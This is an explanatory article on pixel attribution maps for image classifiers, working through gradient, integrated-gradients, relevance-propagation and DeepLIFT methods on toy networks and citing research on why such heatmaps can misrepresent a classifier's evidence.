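# Pixel attribution maps and why they are unreliable as heatmaps of a classifier's evidence

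## What a pixel attribution map is meant to show

A pixel attribution map is an array with one number for every pixel of an image. Each number represents how much that pixel contributes to an image classifier's score for a class such as "dog" or "volcano". Researchers usually display the array as a coloured heatmap laid over the original image. Readers tend to take the bright areas for the classifier's evidence, meaning the image content whose presence raises the score for the class.

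The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists several names for these maps, including "sensitivity map", "saliency map" and "feature attribution". "Saliency map" also has an older meaning in computer vision, a map of what draws the human eye. Researchers check maps of that kind against eye-tracker recordings, and some of the older algorithms use only the image, comparing each pixel's brightness with that of all the others. An attribution map concerns a particular classifier, and it may well mark something that no person would look at.

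### From an image to a score

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. Each colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 input numbers (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*). The classifier uses these numbers to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each possible class.

A convolutional classifier turns pixels into logits through a series of layers. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a large result where a bright area is just left of a dark one. On a plain wall, the result is near zero if the weights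 cancel and the bias is small. Each result is a hidden unit, and all the units in a layer that apply the same filter at different positions make up a channel. The next layer applies its own filters to these channels, so its units can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

Two simpler operations come between the filters. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Pooling shrinks the array, most commonly by keeping only the largest value in each small block of units (max-pooling). Many networks have fully connected layers near the end, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. The last layer outputs the logits. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the right class tends to get the highest logit.

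A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. If a classifier has two classes with logits of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of about 88%. If the second logit drops to −1, that probability rises to about 95%, although the first logit has not changed. A pixel can therefore make "dog" more probable just by lowering the logit for "cat", which is why many attribution methods use the logit instead of the probability.

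The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes when the pixel's value changes very slightly. If increasing the pixel by 0.001 raises the logit by 0.003, the gradient is about 3. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all pixels together by starting at the logit and working backwards through the layers. At a convolutional layer, it multiplies by the same filter weights used in the forward pass. At a max-pooling layer, it sends the gradient only to the unit that had the largest value in its block. At a ReLU, it passes the gradient on where the ReLU's input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four units whose values before the ReLU are 1, 0, −1 and −10. Gradients of 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 arrive from the layer above, and only the 0.4 gets through because only the first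 unit's value was positive.

The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares this with changing the inputs one at a time, which would need at least one run of the model per input. For an ordinary photograph, that means at least tens of thousands of runs.

### The first gradient maps for deep classifiers

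Convolutional networks date from around 1990, but they came to dominate image recognition only after 2012, when one reached an error rate of 16.4% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) reported these figures in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* and complained that there was still little insight into how the models achieved them. One of their remedies was to cover parts of an image and observe how the classifier's output changed.

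In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman built their maps from the gradient, which takes less compute. Baehrens and colleagues had done something similar for Bayesian classifiers in 2010, but these were the first gradient maps for deep classifiers. The network had five convolutional and three fully connected layers and was trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. For each test image, the researchers took the highest-scoring class and computed the gradient of its logit with respect to every input number. They then took absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

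Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S = w·I + b. They argued that the size of a pixel's weight in such a model defines its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates its score close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradients. The map therefore picks out the pixels that need the least change to move the score the most. They expected these pixels to lie where the object is.

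That last step is an assumption, which the researchers tested indirectly by entering the maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where a system must draw a box around the object. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. This is respectable for a network trained without boxes, and it beat the 50.0% error of the group's entry from the year before, which was trained with them. But the map was only the start of the procedure. The researchers took the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients as a sample of the object's colours and the 30% with the smallest as a sample of the background's, and a separate segmentation program then traced the object by colour. They needed the program because the map might catch only the most distinctive part of an object. The result therefore shows that large gradients fall on the object often enough to give a segmentation program a starting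 point, but not that the map outlines the object.

### Sensitivity, contribution and localisation

A pixel attribution map can be read as showing sensitivity, contribution or localisation. Sensitivity is how fast the score changes as a pixel changes. Contribution is the part of the score that a stated rule assigns to the pixel. Localisation is how much of the highlighting falls on the object or other intended region. A person who sees a bright patch on a dog can easily conclude that small changes there would alter the score, that the score came from there, and that the dog is there. The gradient directly supports only the first conclusion.

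Sensitivity and contribution differ even in a simple linear classifier. Suppose an image has just two pixels, a and b, with brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the classifier's score is y = 3a − 2b. If a is nearly black, at 0.1, and b is nearly white, at 0.9, the score is 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5.

| Pixel | Value | Sensitivity | Contribution | Score if the pixel turns black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
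| a | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| b | 0.9 | −2 | −1.8 | 0.3 |

Pixel a has the larger sensitivity in magnitude, since the same small change in pixel value moves the score 1.5 times as much at a as at b. Pixel b has a much larger contribution in magnitude, since turning it black raises the score by 1.8, while turning a black lowers it by only 0.3. The sensitivities are the same for every image this classifier could receive, so they cannot explain what sets this image apart. Each contribution is the pixel's sensitivity times its value, measured from a black image as the baseline. This calculation is uncontroversial for a linear model, but a deep network needs a rule for dividing its score among the pixels, and there are several.

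Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with an investment example. Suppose that capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An extra dollar adds more to the final sum if it goes into the second. But if the investor began with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final sum and the second for only $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities (here 1.05 and 10) "local" attributions and contributions (here $105,000 and $10,000) "global" ones. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the labels the other way round, calling the bare coefficients of a linear model global and the coefficients times the inputs local.

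Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the distinction with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. They argue that a sensitivity map would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and raise the score. But the evidence for a rooster is in the red comb and wattle, not the flowers. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, make the more general point that sensitivity in a car detector concerns what would make the image more or less of a car, while people usually want to know what makes it a car at all.

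*Seeing Why* (2026), a study of quantum and optical image classifiers, provides some experimental support for this, though in an unusual kind of model. It ranked pixels by several methods, erased the top-ranked ones and measured how much accuracy fell. For small deletions, the plain gradient did little better than a random order, which the study attributes to the gradient not being multiplied by the pixel's own value. As the study acknowledges, the comparison somewhat favours contributions, because erasing a pixel sets it to the baseline from which contributions are measured.

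Contributions also have a limitation: they may not show how changing the inputs would change the score. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, consider the score x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1). Measured from zero, each input contributes +1 to the score of 2, but raising both inputs equally leaves the score unchanged. Hui and colleagues count that as a failure, since climate scientists want to know which pattern in the ocean would shift a forecast. For a reader who wants to know where an existing score came from, (1, 1) is the correct answer. Which kind of map is better depends on its purpose, and heatmaps are seldom labelled with it.

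Contributions can also be negative, as pixel b shows, and this is true of hidden units as well as pixels. A hidden unit's value is never negative after a ReLU, but *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a highly active unit can still lower the score. Strong activity is therefore not necessarily evidence for the class.

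Localisation is a separate matter because it compares the map with the scene rather than with the classifier's score. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) measures both faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what changes the output, and the map's overlap with regions that people have annotated. It tests faithfulness by masking parts of the image in the order the map ranks them. A method can do well on one measure and less well on the other. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), a new kind of map beat three established ones on masking tests with photographs of birds and pets, but Score-CAM, one of the older methods, matched the full outline of the animal better in both sets. A likely reason is that a classifier may need only a distinctive part,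 such as a beak, to identify the species.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that a detector of AI-generated images may rely on a faint texture spread over the whole picture rather than on any particular object. A map that highlighted a compact patch would then misrepresent the detector's evidence, however convincing it looked.

### What a reliable heatmap of evidence would have to do

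A heatmap of the evidence should, first of all, mark the content that raises the score. In the two-pixel example, it should mark only a. A heatmap of absolute contributions would make b brightest, even though b lowers the score.

The map should also leave everything else unmarked. Otherwise, a map that highlighted the entire image would count as correct, because it would include all the evidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, sets a similar standard: an explanation should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. This standard includes regions that lower the score as well as those that raise it, so a heatmap of evidence for a class must also distinguish between the two.

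Finally, the map has to depend on the trained classifier. An edge detector, which draws a line wherever the colour changes abruptly, produces neat outlines of dogs and roosters without any classifier. If an attribution method produces much the same picture, and still does so after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, the picture cannot reflect much of what the network learned. Hui and colleagues report that Bommer and colleagues' 2024 assessment of explanation methods in geoscience included a related requirement that an explanation should change when the model's parameters are changed at random or when a different class is being explained.

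A reliable heatmap does not have to match the object's outline, although many evaluations require it to. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a reliable heatmap will mark the water, which will look wrong but reveal a fault in the classifier.

A heatmap that looks better can also be less faithful to the network. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared two heatmap methods on 200 test images and found that the sharper maps were less faithful. When the researchers kept only the region that the sharper map had marked, the classifier's confidence fell by 97.4% on average, because the mask had removed surroundings that the network used. Ancona and colleagues had warned years earlier that people favour explanations that match their own expectations over methods that may reflect the network more closely.

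Attribution maps are hard to check because nobody has a correct map to compare them with. *Saliency Maps* shows a bowl of ramen that a standard network correctly classified as "soup bowl" with a probability of 50%. One method's heatmap marks the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while another marks the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have relied on the combination of eggs and chopsticks, or on the shape of the bowl and a few ingredients. Either explanation would make sense to a person, and the pictures alone don't show which is right.

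## How a classifier's score is divided among hidden units and pixels

Several methods divide a classifier's score among the pixels, and they can give the same pixel opposite signs. A network with three pixels and two hidden units is small enough to show why. Its pixels, from left to right, have the values x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.8 and x₃ = 0.2, and the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 0.2,  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃) = 0.6,  y = 2h₁ + h₂ = 1.

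Each hidden unit is an edge detector that is active when a pixel is brighter than the one to its right. This image gets darker from left to right, so both units are active. Unit h₁ raises the score by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and h₂ raises it by 0.6.

### Input times gradient

The backward pass starts at the score and multiplies by the weights of the last layer, which gives a gradient of 2 at h₁ and 1 at h₂. Both ReLUs have positive inputs, so they pass the gradient back unchanged. The first layer's weights then turn the 2 at h₁ into 2 at x₁ and −2 at x₂, and the 1 at h₂ into 1 at x₂ and −1 at x₃. Adding the values at each pixel gives the gradient (2, −1, −1).

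Input times gradient multiplies each of these numbers by the pixel's value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ

The resulting map is (2, −0.8, −0.2), and its entries add up to 1, which is exactly the score.

*Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer, 2021) shows why the pixels' contributions add up to the score. For any one image, each layer acts as its weight matrix with the rows of the inactive units set to zero. Multiplying these masked matrices together gives one weight per pixel, and these weights are the gradient. The deep network is therefore a linear classifier for that image, and each pixel contributes its value times its weight, as in the two-pixel linear model. A different image may activate different units and so have different weights.

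### Bias terms and saturation

The argument assumes that the network has no bias terms, and most networks have them. Suppose h₁ has a bias of −0.1, so that h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) = 0.1 and the score is 0.8. The gradient is still (2, −1, −1), and input times gradient still gives (2, −0.8, −0.2). These numbers add up to 1, which is 0.2 too much. The difference belongs to the bias, whose value of −0.1 times its own gradient of 2 is −0.2. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the general formula for ReLU networks:

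y = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂y/∂bₖ

Here k runs over all the biases in the network. Input times gradient keeps only the first sum, so it is complete only if the second sum is zero.

The bias terms can be large. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). If x is slightly above 10, the output is close to zero, but input times gradient assigns about +10 to x and −10 to the bias. If x is slightly below 10, both get zero. A tiny change in the image can therefore create or remove a contribution of 10. Srinivas and Fleuret found that the largest biases in practical networks are often implicit, such as those in batch normalisation, which rescales hidden units using averages recorded during training. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites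 a model that kept more than 30% accuracy on a 100-class test using only its bias terms.

Saturation is the extreme case. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so input times gradient assigns nothing to x, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the score from 1 to 0. In a ReLU network without biases, the entries of an input-times-gradient map add up to the score, so they cannot all be zero when the score is positive.

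Removing inputs one at a time can also fail to reveal saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje give an example in which the output reaches its maximum once two inputs sum to 1. When both inputs are 1, switching off either one leaves the output unchanged, so each seems irrelevant.

Srinivas and Fleuret address this by keeping the bias terms. Their "full-gradients" consist of the input gradients and, for each bias, the bias times its gradient. In the three-pixel network with the added bias, the pixels account for 1 and the bias for −0.2, which gives the correct score of 0.8. For the saturated function at x = 2, the whole score is assigned to the constant 1 at the front of the formula and none to x. The terms add up exactly to the score, but they do not show which part of the image mattered.

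A convolutional channel applies the same bias at every position, so its bias terms form a small map. Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad method makes a heatmap by enlarging these maps to the size of the image and adding them to the input-times-gradient map. Before adding, it takes absolute values and rescales each map to between 0 and 1. The heatmap therefore lacks the completeness of the full-gradients, because its total no longer equals the score. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* notes that the implementation also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers.

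### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by looking at more than one image. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the real image x. It averages the gradient along the way:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ dt, with the gradient taken at the image x′ + t(x − x′)

A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The method is complete because each small step along the path changes the score by the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the change in the pixel, and these changes add up to y(x) − y(x′). If the baseline's score is near zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues say it is for black images, the map divides nearly the whole score among the pixels.

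For the saturated function, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so its average is 0.5, and x gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. In the three-pixel network with the added bias, the input to the first ReLU is 0.2t − 0.1, which is negative for the first half of the path from black. The average gradient through h₁ is therefore half its value at the end of the path. The map becomes (1, 0, −0.2), which adds up to the score of 0.8. The middle pixel's value is now 0, compared with −0.8 under input times gradient.

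The two methods agree in a ReLU network with no biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that the gradient of such a network is the same everywhere on the straight line from a zero baseline to the image, so one backward pass gives the exact integral. They therefore propose removing the biases from ordinary networks, and report that accuracy fell surprisingly little in the two applications they tried.

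The straight line needs to be justified because other paths from the baseline to the image also give complete attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Later work found other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still depends on assumptions.

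The proofs leave open how to divide some scores, such as min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole score of 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, gives each input one half. It switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their real ones and averages each input's effect over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

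Averaging along a path also makes the map depend on images other than the one being explained. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are greater than 1. Integrated gradients from zero gives attributions of (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at the point (4, 4). It ranks x₂ higher at the first point and x₁ higher at the second, even though the function is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at both.

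Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no map with one number per pixel can, in general, both account for the score and stay the same wherever the network applies the same linear formula. A linear formula for D pixels has D weights and a constant, one more number than the map has. The theorem formalizes the conflict between sensitivity and contribution. It is less damaging to contribution maps than it may sound, because contributions should change from image to image.

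### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that divides the score one layer at a time. The output unit starts with a "relevance" equal to the score. The method then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, keeping the total the same from layer to layer.

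Conservation of the total is a weak requirement, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample. If a rule divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution, the total is correct, but every input gets the same sign as the score, so nothing ever counts against the class. The method therefore needs a more specific rule, and Bach and colleagues offer two.

Let aᵢ be the value of unit i in the lower layer, wᵢⱼ its weight in unit j, and zⱼ the total input to unit j, including the bias. The epsilon rule is

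Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by something close to zero. With ε = 0, the three-pixel network divides its score of 1 into 0.4 for h₁ and 0.6 for h₂. The input to h₁ is 0.2, the result of +1 from x₁ and −0.8 from x₂. As 1 is five times 0.2 and −0.8 is −4 times 0.2, x₁ gets 5 × 0.4 = 2 and x₂ gets −4 × 0.4 = −1.6. The same calculation for h₂ gives 0.8 to x₂ and −0.2 to x₃. The total is (2, −0.8, −0.2), which is the input-times-gradient map.

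*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that this happens because an active ReLU's output equals its input, so the division by zⱼ cancels out and leaves only weights and pixel values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the rule as input times gradient, because that needs no division and therefore no ε. The equivalence depends on the activation function. Ancona and colleagues proved that the epsilon rule replaces the slope of each activation function f with the ratio f(z)/z. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that equals 0.5 at z = 0, this ratio becomes very large near zero, and they found that the attributions then concentrate on a few inputs.

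The epsilon rule is not complete in general. A bias absorbs the fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of a unit's relevance, and ε absorbs some more. If ε is 0.1 in both layers of the three-pixel network, the map shrinks to about (1.21, −0.35, −0.16), whose entries add up to only 0.71.

The alpha-beta rule separates the inputs that push a unit up from those that push it down. In its current form, it is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / zⱼ⁻] · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

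The superscript + keeps only positive contributions, and − keeps only the size of negative ones. Their totals, including the bias, are zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻. Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1, so their β is the current β with its sign reversed. The denominators no longer shrink when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, so the rule avoids the fivefold amplification at h₁.

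With α = 1 and β = 0, all of h₁'s relevance goes to x₁ and all of h₂'s goes to x₂, so the map is (0.4, 0.6, 0). With α = 2 and β = 1 in the first layer, and the score still split 0.4 to 0.6 between the hidden units, the map is (0.8, 0.8, −0.6). All these maps add up to 1, but the middle pixel gets −0.8 from the epsilon rule and 0.6 or 0.8 from the alpha-beta rule, so completeness does not determine whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

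Turning the middle pixel black raises the score from 1 to 2, because the left edge gains more than the right edge loses. The negative sign of the pixel's attribution is therefore right for a reader who wants to know how its brightness affects the score. But turning x₁ black lowers the score by only 0.4, although the epsilon rule and input times gradient both assign it 2. The drop is smaller because the unit h₁ cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero before x₁ is fully black.

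### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje designed DeepLIFT to combine the single backward pass of relevance propagation with an explicit baseline. The method runs the network on the baseline and on the image, and records how much every unit changes between the two. In the backward pass, it treats linear layers as usual, but at each ReLU it replaces the gradient with the average slope between the two runs:

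Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · mᵢ, with [f(z) − f(z′)] / (z − z′) in place of the slope of each activation function f

Here z and z′ are the activation function's inputs for the image and the baseline, and mᵢ is the value the backward pass produces at pixel i. This is the "Rescale" version of the method. Its attributions add up to y(x) − y(x′), a property that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje call "summation-to-delta".

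In the three-pixel network with the added bias, the input to h₁ goes from −0.1 for a black image to 0.1, while its output goes from 0 to 0.1. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and DeepLIFT's map is (1, 0, −0.2), the same as with integrated gradients but without the many gradient calculations. For the unit ReLU(x − 10), DeepLIFT assigns x only the small amount by which the output exceeds zero, so the sudden jump disappears. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated integrated gradients well in most of their tests. The exceptions were networks that multiply hidden units together, for which DeepLIFT is no longer complete.

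Sundararajan and colleagues also object that relevance propagation and DeepLIFT may give different maps for two networks that compute the same function with different internal weights, because average slopes do not combine across layers as gradients do. This objection applies to rules that depend on how the network computes the function, such as the alpha-beta rule, but not to the epsilon rule with ε = 0 in a ReLU network, which reduces to the gradient times the input.

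The table gives the results for the toy network, with black as the baseline where the method needs one.

| Method | Map without bias (score 1) | Map with a bias of −0.1 on h₁ (score 0.8) | What the numbers add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | (2, −0.8, −0.2) | (2, −0.8, −0.2) | Score minus the bias terms |
| Full-gradients | (2, −0.8, −0.2) | (2, −0.8, −0.2), and −0.2 for the bias | Score |
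| Integrated gradients | (2, −0.8, −0.2) | (1, 0, −0.2) | Difference from the baseline's score |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (2, −0.8, −0.2) | (1, 0, −0.2) | Difference from the baseline's score, unless units multiply |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0 | (2, −0.8, −0.2) | (2, −0.8, −0.2) | Score minus what biases absorb |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 1, β = 0 | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0.2, 0.6, 0) | Score minus what biases absorb |
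| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 in the first layer | (0.8, 0.8, −0.6) | (0.4, 1.02, −0.6) | Score minus what biases absorb |

### The backward pass as a game

Ancona and colleagues had already expressed most of these methods with one formula, an input difference multiplied by some version of the gradient, but the alpha-beta rule did not fit. *Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) includes that rule by describing the backward pass as a game between two players. It builds on Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's proof that a ReLU network's output equals the value of such a game.

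In the Stopping Game, play begins at the output and moves down towards the pixels. At each hidden unit, the player whose turn it is can stop, for a payoff of zero, or collect the unit's bias and continue. A rational player stops whenever continuing is worth less than zero, so the unit's value is max(0, z), where z is the value of continuing. If the player continues, the game moves to one of the unit's inputs, chosen at random with probability proportional to the size of its weight. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a multiplying factor restores the original size of the weights.

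The gradient at a pixel is then the total weight of the routes that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the total weight of those that reach it on the opponent's turn. In the three-pixel network, a route of weight 2 reaches x₁ through h₁ on the first player's turn, so the gradient there is 2. A route of weight 2 reaches x₂ through h₁ on the opponent's turn, and a route of weight 1 reaches it through h₂ on the first player's turn, so the gradient is 1 − 2 = −1. A route of weight 1 reaches x₃ on the opponent's turn, which gives −1. These are the same gradients as before.

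The Routing Game lets the players choose the route and gives them a bonus for randomising their choices. At the standard bonus size, the best strategy is to pick each input with a probability proportional to its contribution aᵢwᵢⱼ, among contributions of the same sign. *Playing the Network Backward* proves that this strategy reproduces the alpha-beta rule for any α and β. Biases and ε become places where play ends early, which accounts for the relevance lost on the way to the input. With a smaller bonus, the players concentrate on the strongest routes.

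The framework also yields new rules, one of which located objects better than every method the researchers compared it with on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The framework does not determine which of the older rules is correct, since the gradient and the alpha-beta rule are solutions of different games on the same network. But it does show how much a map leaves out. The middle pixel's gradient of −1 combines routes of weights 2 and 1 with opposite signs, and the map would show the same value for a single negative route of weight 1.

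### From hidden units back to pixels

Melander and colleagues keep part of that lost information by recording which hidden unit each part of the map came through. They start from the chain rule, which for any one hidden layer is

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂y/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Ordinary backpropagation adds up the terms for all hidden units on its way to the pixels. Melander and colleagues postpone this addition and multiply each term by the pixel's difference from the baseline:

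Cᵢⱼ = (∂y/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Cᵢⱼ is the part of unit j's contribution that belongs to pixel i. Adding over the pixels gives the contribution of the unit, and adding over the units gives the contribution of the pixel, which is input times gradient again. For a channel or any other group of units in the layer, the maps of its members simply add up. With a black baseline, the three-pixel network gives these numbers:

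| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Unit's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | −1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Pixel's contribution | 2 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1 |

Both hidden units support the class, yet two of the three pixels get negative values. The unit h₁ detects that x₁ is brighter than x₂. This evidence depends on both pixels together, but the formula has to divide it between them, giving +2 to x₁ and −1.6 to x₂, for a net contribution of only 0.4. A negative pixel may therefore be part of the evidence for the class, and a display that keeps only positive values, as Melander and colleagues' does, removes that part.

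The formula uses the gradient at the image itself, so it inherits the problems with biases and saturation. The version based on integrated gradients averages the product of the two gradients along the path from the baseline:

Cᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dt

Summing over the units now gives the pixel's integrated gradient, and summing over both units and pixels gives y(x) − y(x′). Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan had earlier defined the same quantity, which they called "conductance", in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018). They note that the total is the same for every hidden layer, so no positive or negative evidence is lost between layers.

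Computed directly, this version needs a separate backward pass for every hidden unit at every step of the path. If only the units' totals matter, one backward pass per step is enough for the whole layer. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) shows that a unit's total equals an integrated gradient computed on the hidden layer itself, and Melander and colleagues derive the same result. Each step multiplies the gradient at the unit by the unit's change since the previous step, and a single backward pass computes these gradients for all the units.

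When the image moves in a straight line, the hidden units follow a curved path. Another option, which Melander and colleagues credit to Lucas and colleagues (2022), is to move the hidden units in a straight line. This also accounts for the whole change in the score, but it does not give a breakdown by pixel.

Melander and colleagues consider one more measure, ActGrad, which multiplies the change in a unit's value by the gradient at the unit. To divide it among pixels, they apply integrated gradients to the unit's value and multiply the result by the final gradient ∂y/∂hⱼ:

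Cᵢⱼ = (∂y/∂hⱼ)(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dt

This agrees with the integrated-gradients version if the part of the network above the hidden layer is linear along the path. If the whole network is linear along the path, the simple gradient version agrees too. Hesse and colleagues' theorem gives one such case, because a ReLU network without biases is linear along the path from a zero baseline to any image. All the variants therefore give the numbers in the table for the original three-pixel network.

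With a bias of −0.1 on h₁, the simple version no longer agrees with ActGrad and integrated gradients. It still assigns h₁ the map (2, −1.6, 0), which sums to 0.4. The other two methods both give (1, −0.8, 0), which sums to 0.2, the amount h₁ contributes to the score (2 × 0.1).

Melander and colleagues use integrated gradients with ten steps to measure the contributions of hidden units and select the important ones, but they draw their pixel maps with the simple version because it requires less computation. Their main network, ResNet-50, uses batch normalisation, which is one of the sources of large implicit biases, so the pixel values in such a map may not add up to the contribution for which the unit was selected. Melander and colleagues judge the maps good enough for their purposes, and their formulas can produce an exact map with more computation.

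### Brightness shifts and the choice of baseline

Adding 0.5 to every pixel of the three-pixel image gives (1.5, 1.3, 0.7). The differences between neighbours stay the same, so the hidden units, the score and the gradient do not change. However, input times gradient changes from (2, −0.8, −0.2) to (3, −1.3, −0.7). The map of h₁ grows to (3, −2.6, 0) and the map of h₂ to (0, 1.3, −0.7). The units' contributions are still 0.4 and 0.6, because each unit's extra positive and negative amounts cancel. A viewer would see stronger positive and negative evidence even though the edges in the image are the same.

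Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated the problem on a trained network. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and made a second version of the data by subtracting 1 from every pixel. To compensate, they changed the biases in the first layer from b to b − w·m, where w stands for a unit's weights and m for the shift. The two networks then give the same output for corresponding images, and both had an accuracy of 98.3%. (The three-pixel network needs no such correction, since the weights of each hidden unit add up to zero.)

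The plain gradient maps were identical for the two networks, but input times gradient, relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero each produced different maps for the two networks. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that these three methods fail "input invariance", the requirement that an explanation should not change when the input is transformed in a way that does not affect the model's output.

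The two maps differ because a baseline of zero means black in the original data and white in the shifted data, so integrated gradients compares the digit with a different picture in each case. When Kindermans and colleagues defined the baseline as the darkest value in the data, it moved with the shift, and the maps were identical. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists among the method's axioms the general property that attributions stay the same if the input and the baseline shift together and the model adjusts for the shift.

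That remedy works only for someone who knows what the shift was. Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again adjusted the biases to keep the outputs the same. The checkerboard then appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they tried, including the black one. One method, PatternAttribution, resisted the manipulation. It derives its reference point from how pixels and outputs vary together in the data. A person who receives only the network and the heatmap has no way to know that the checkerboard was added to the data and so, arguably, should be added to the baseline too.

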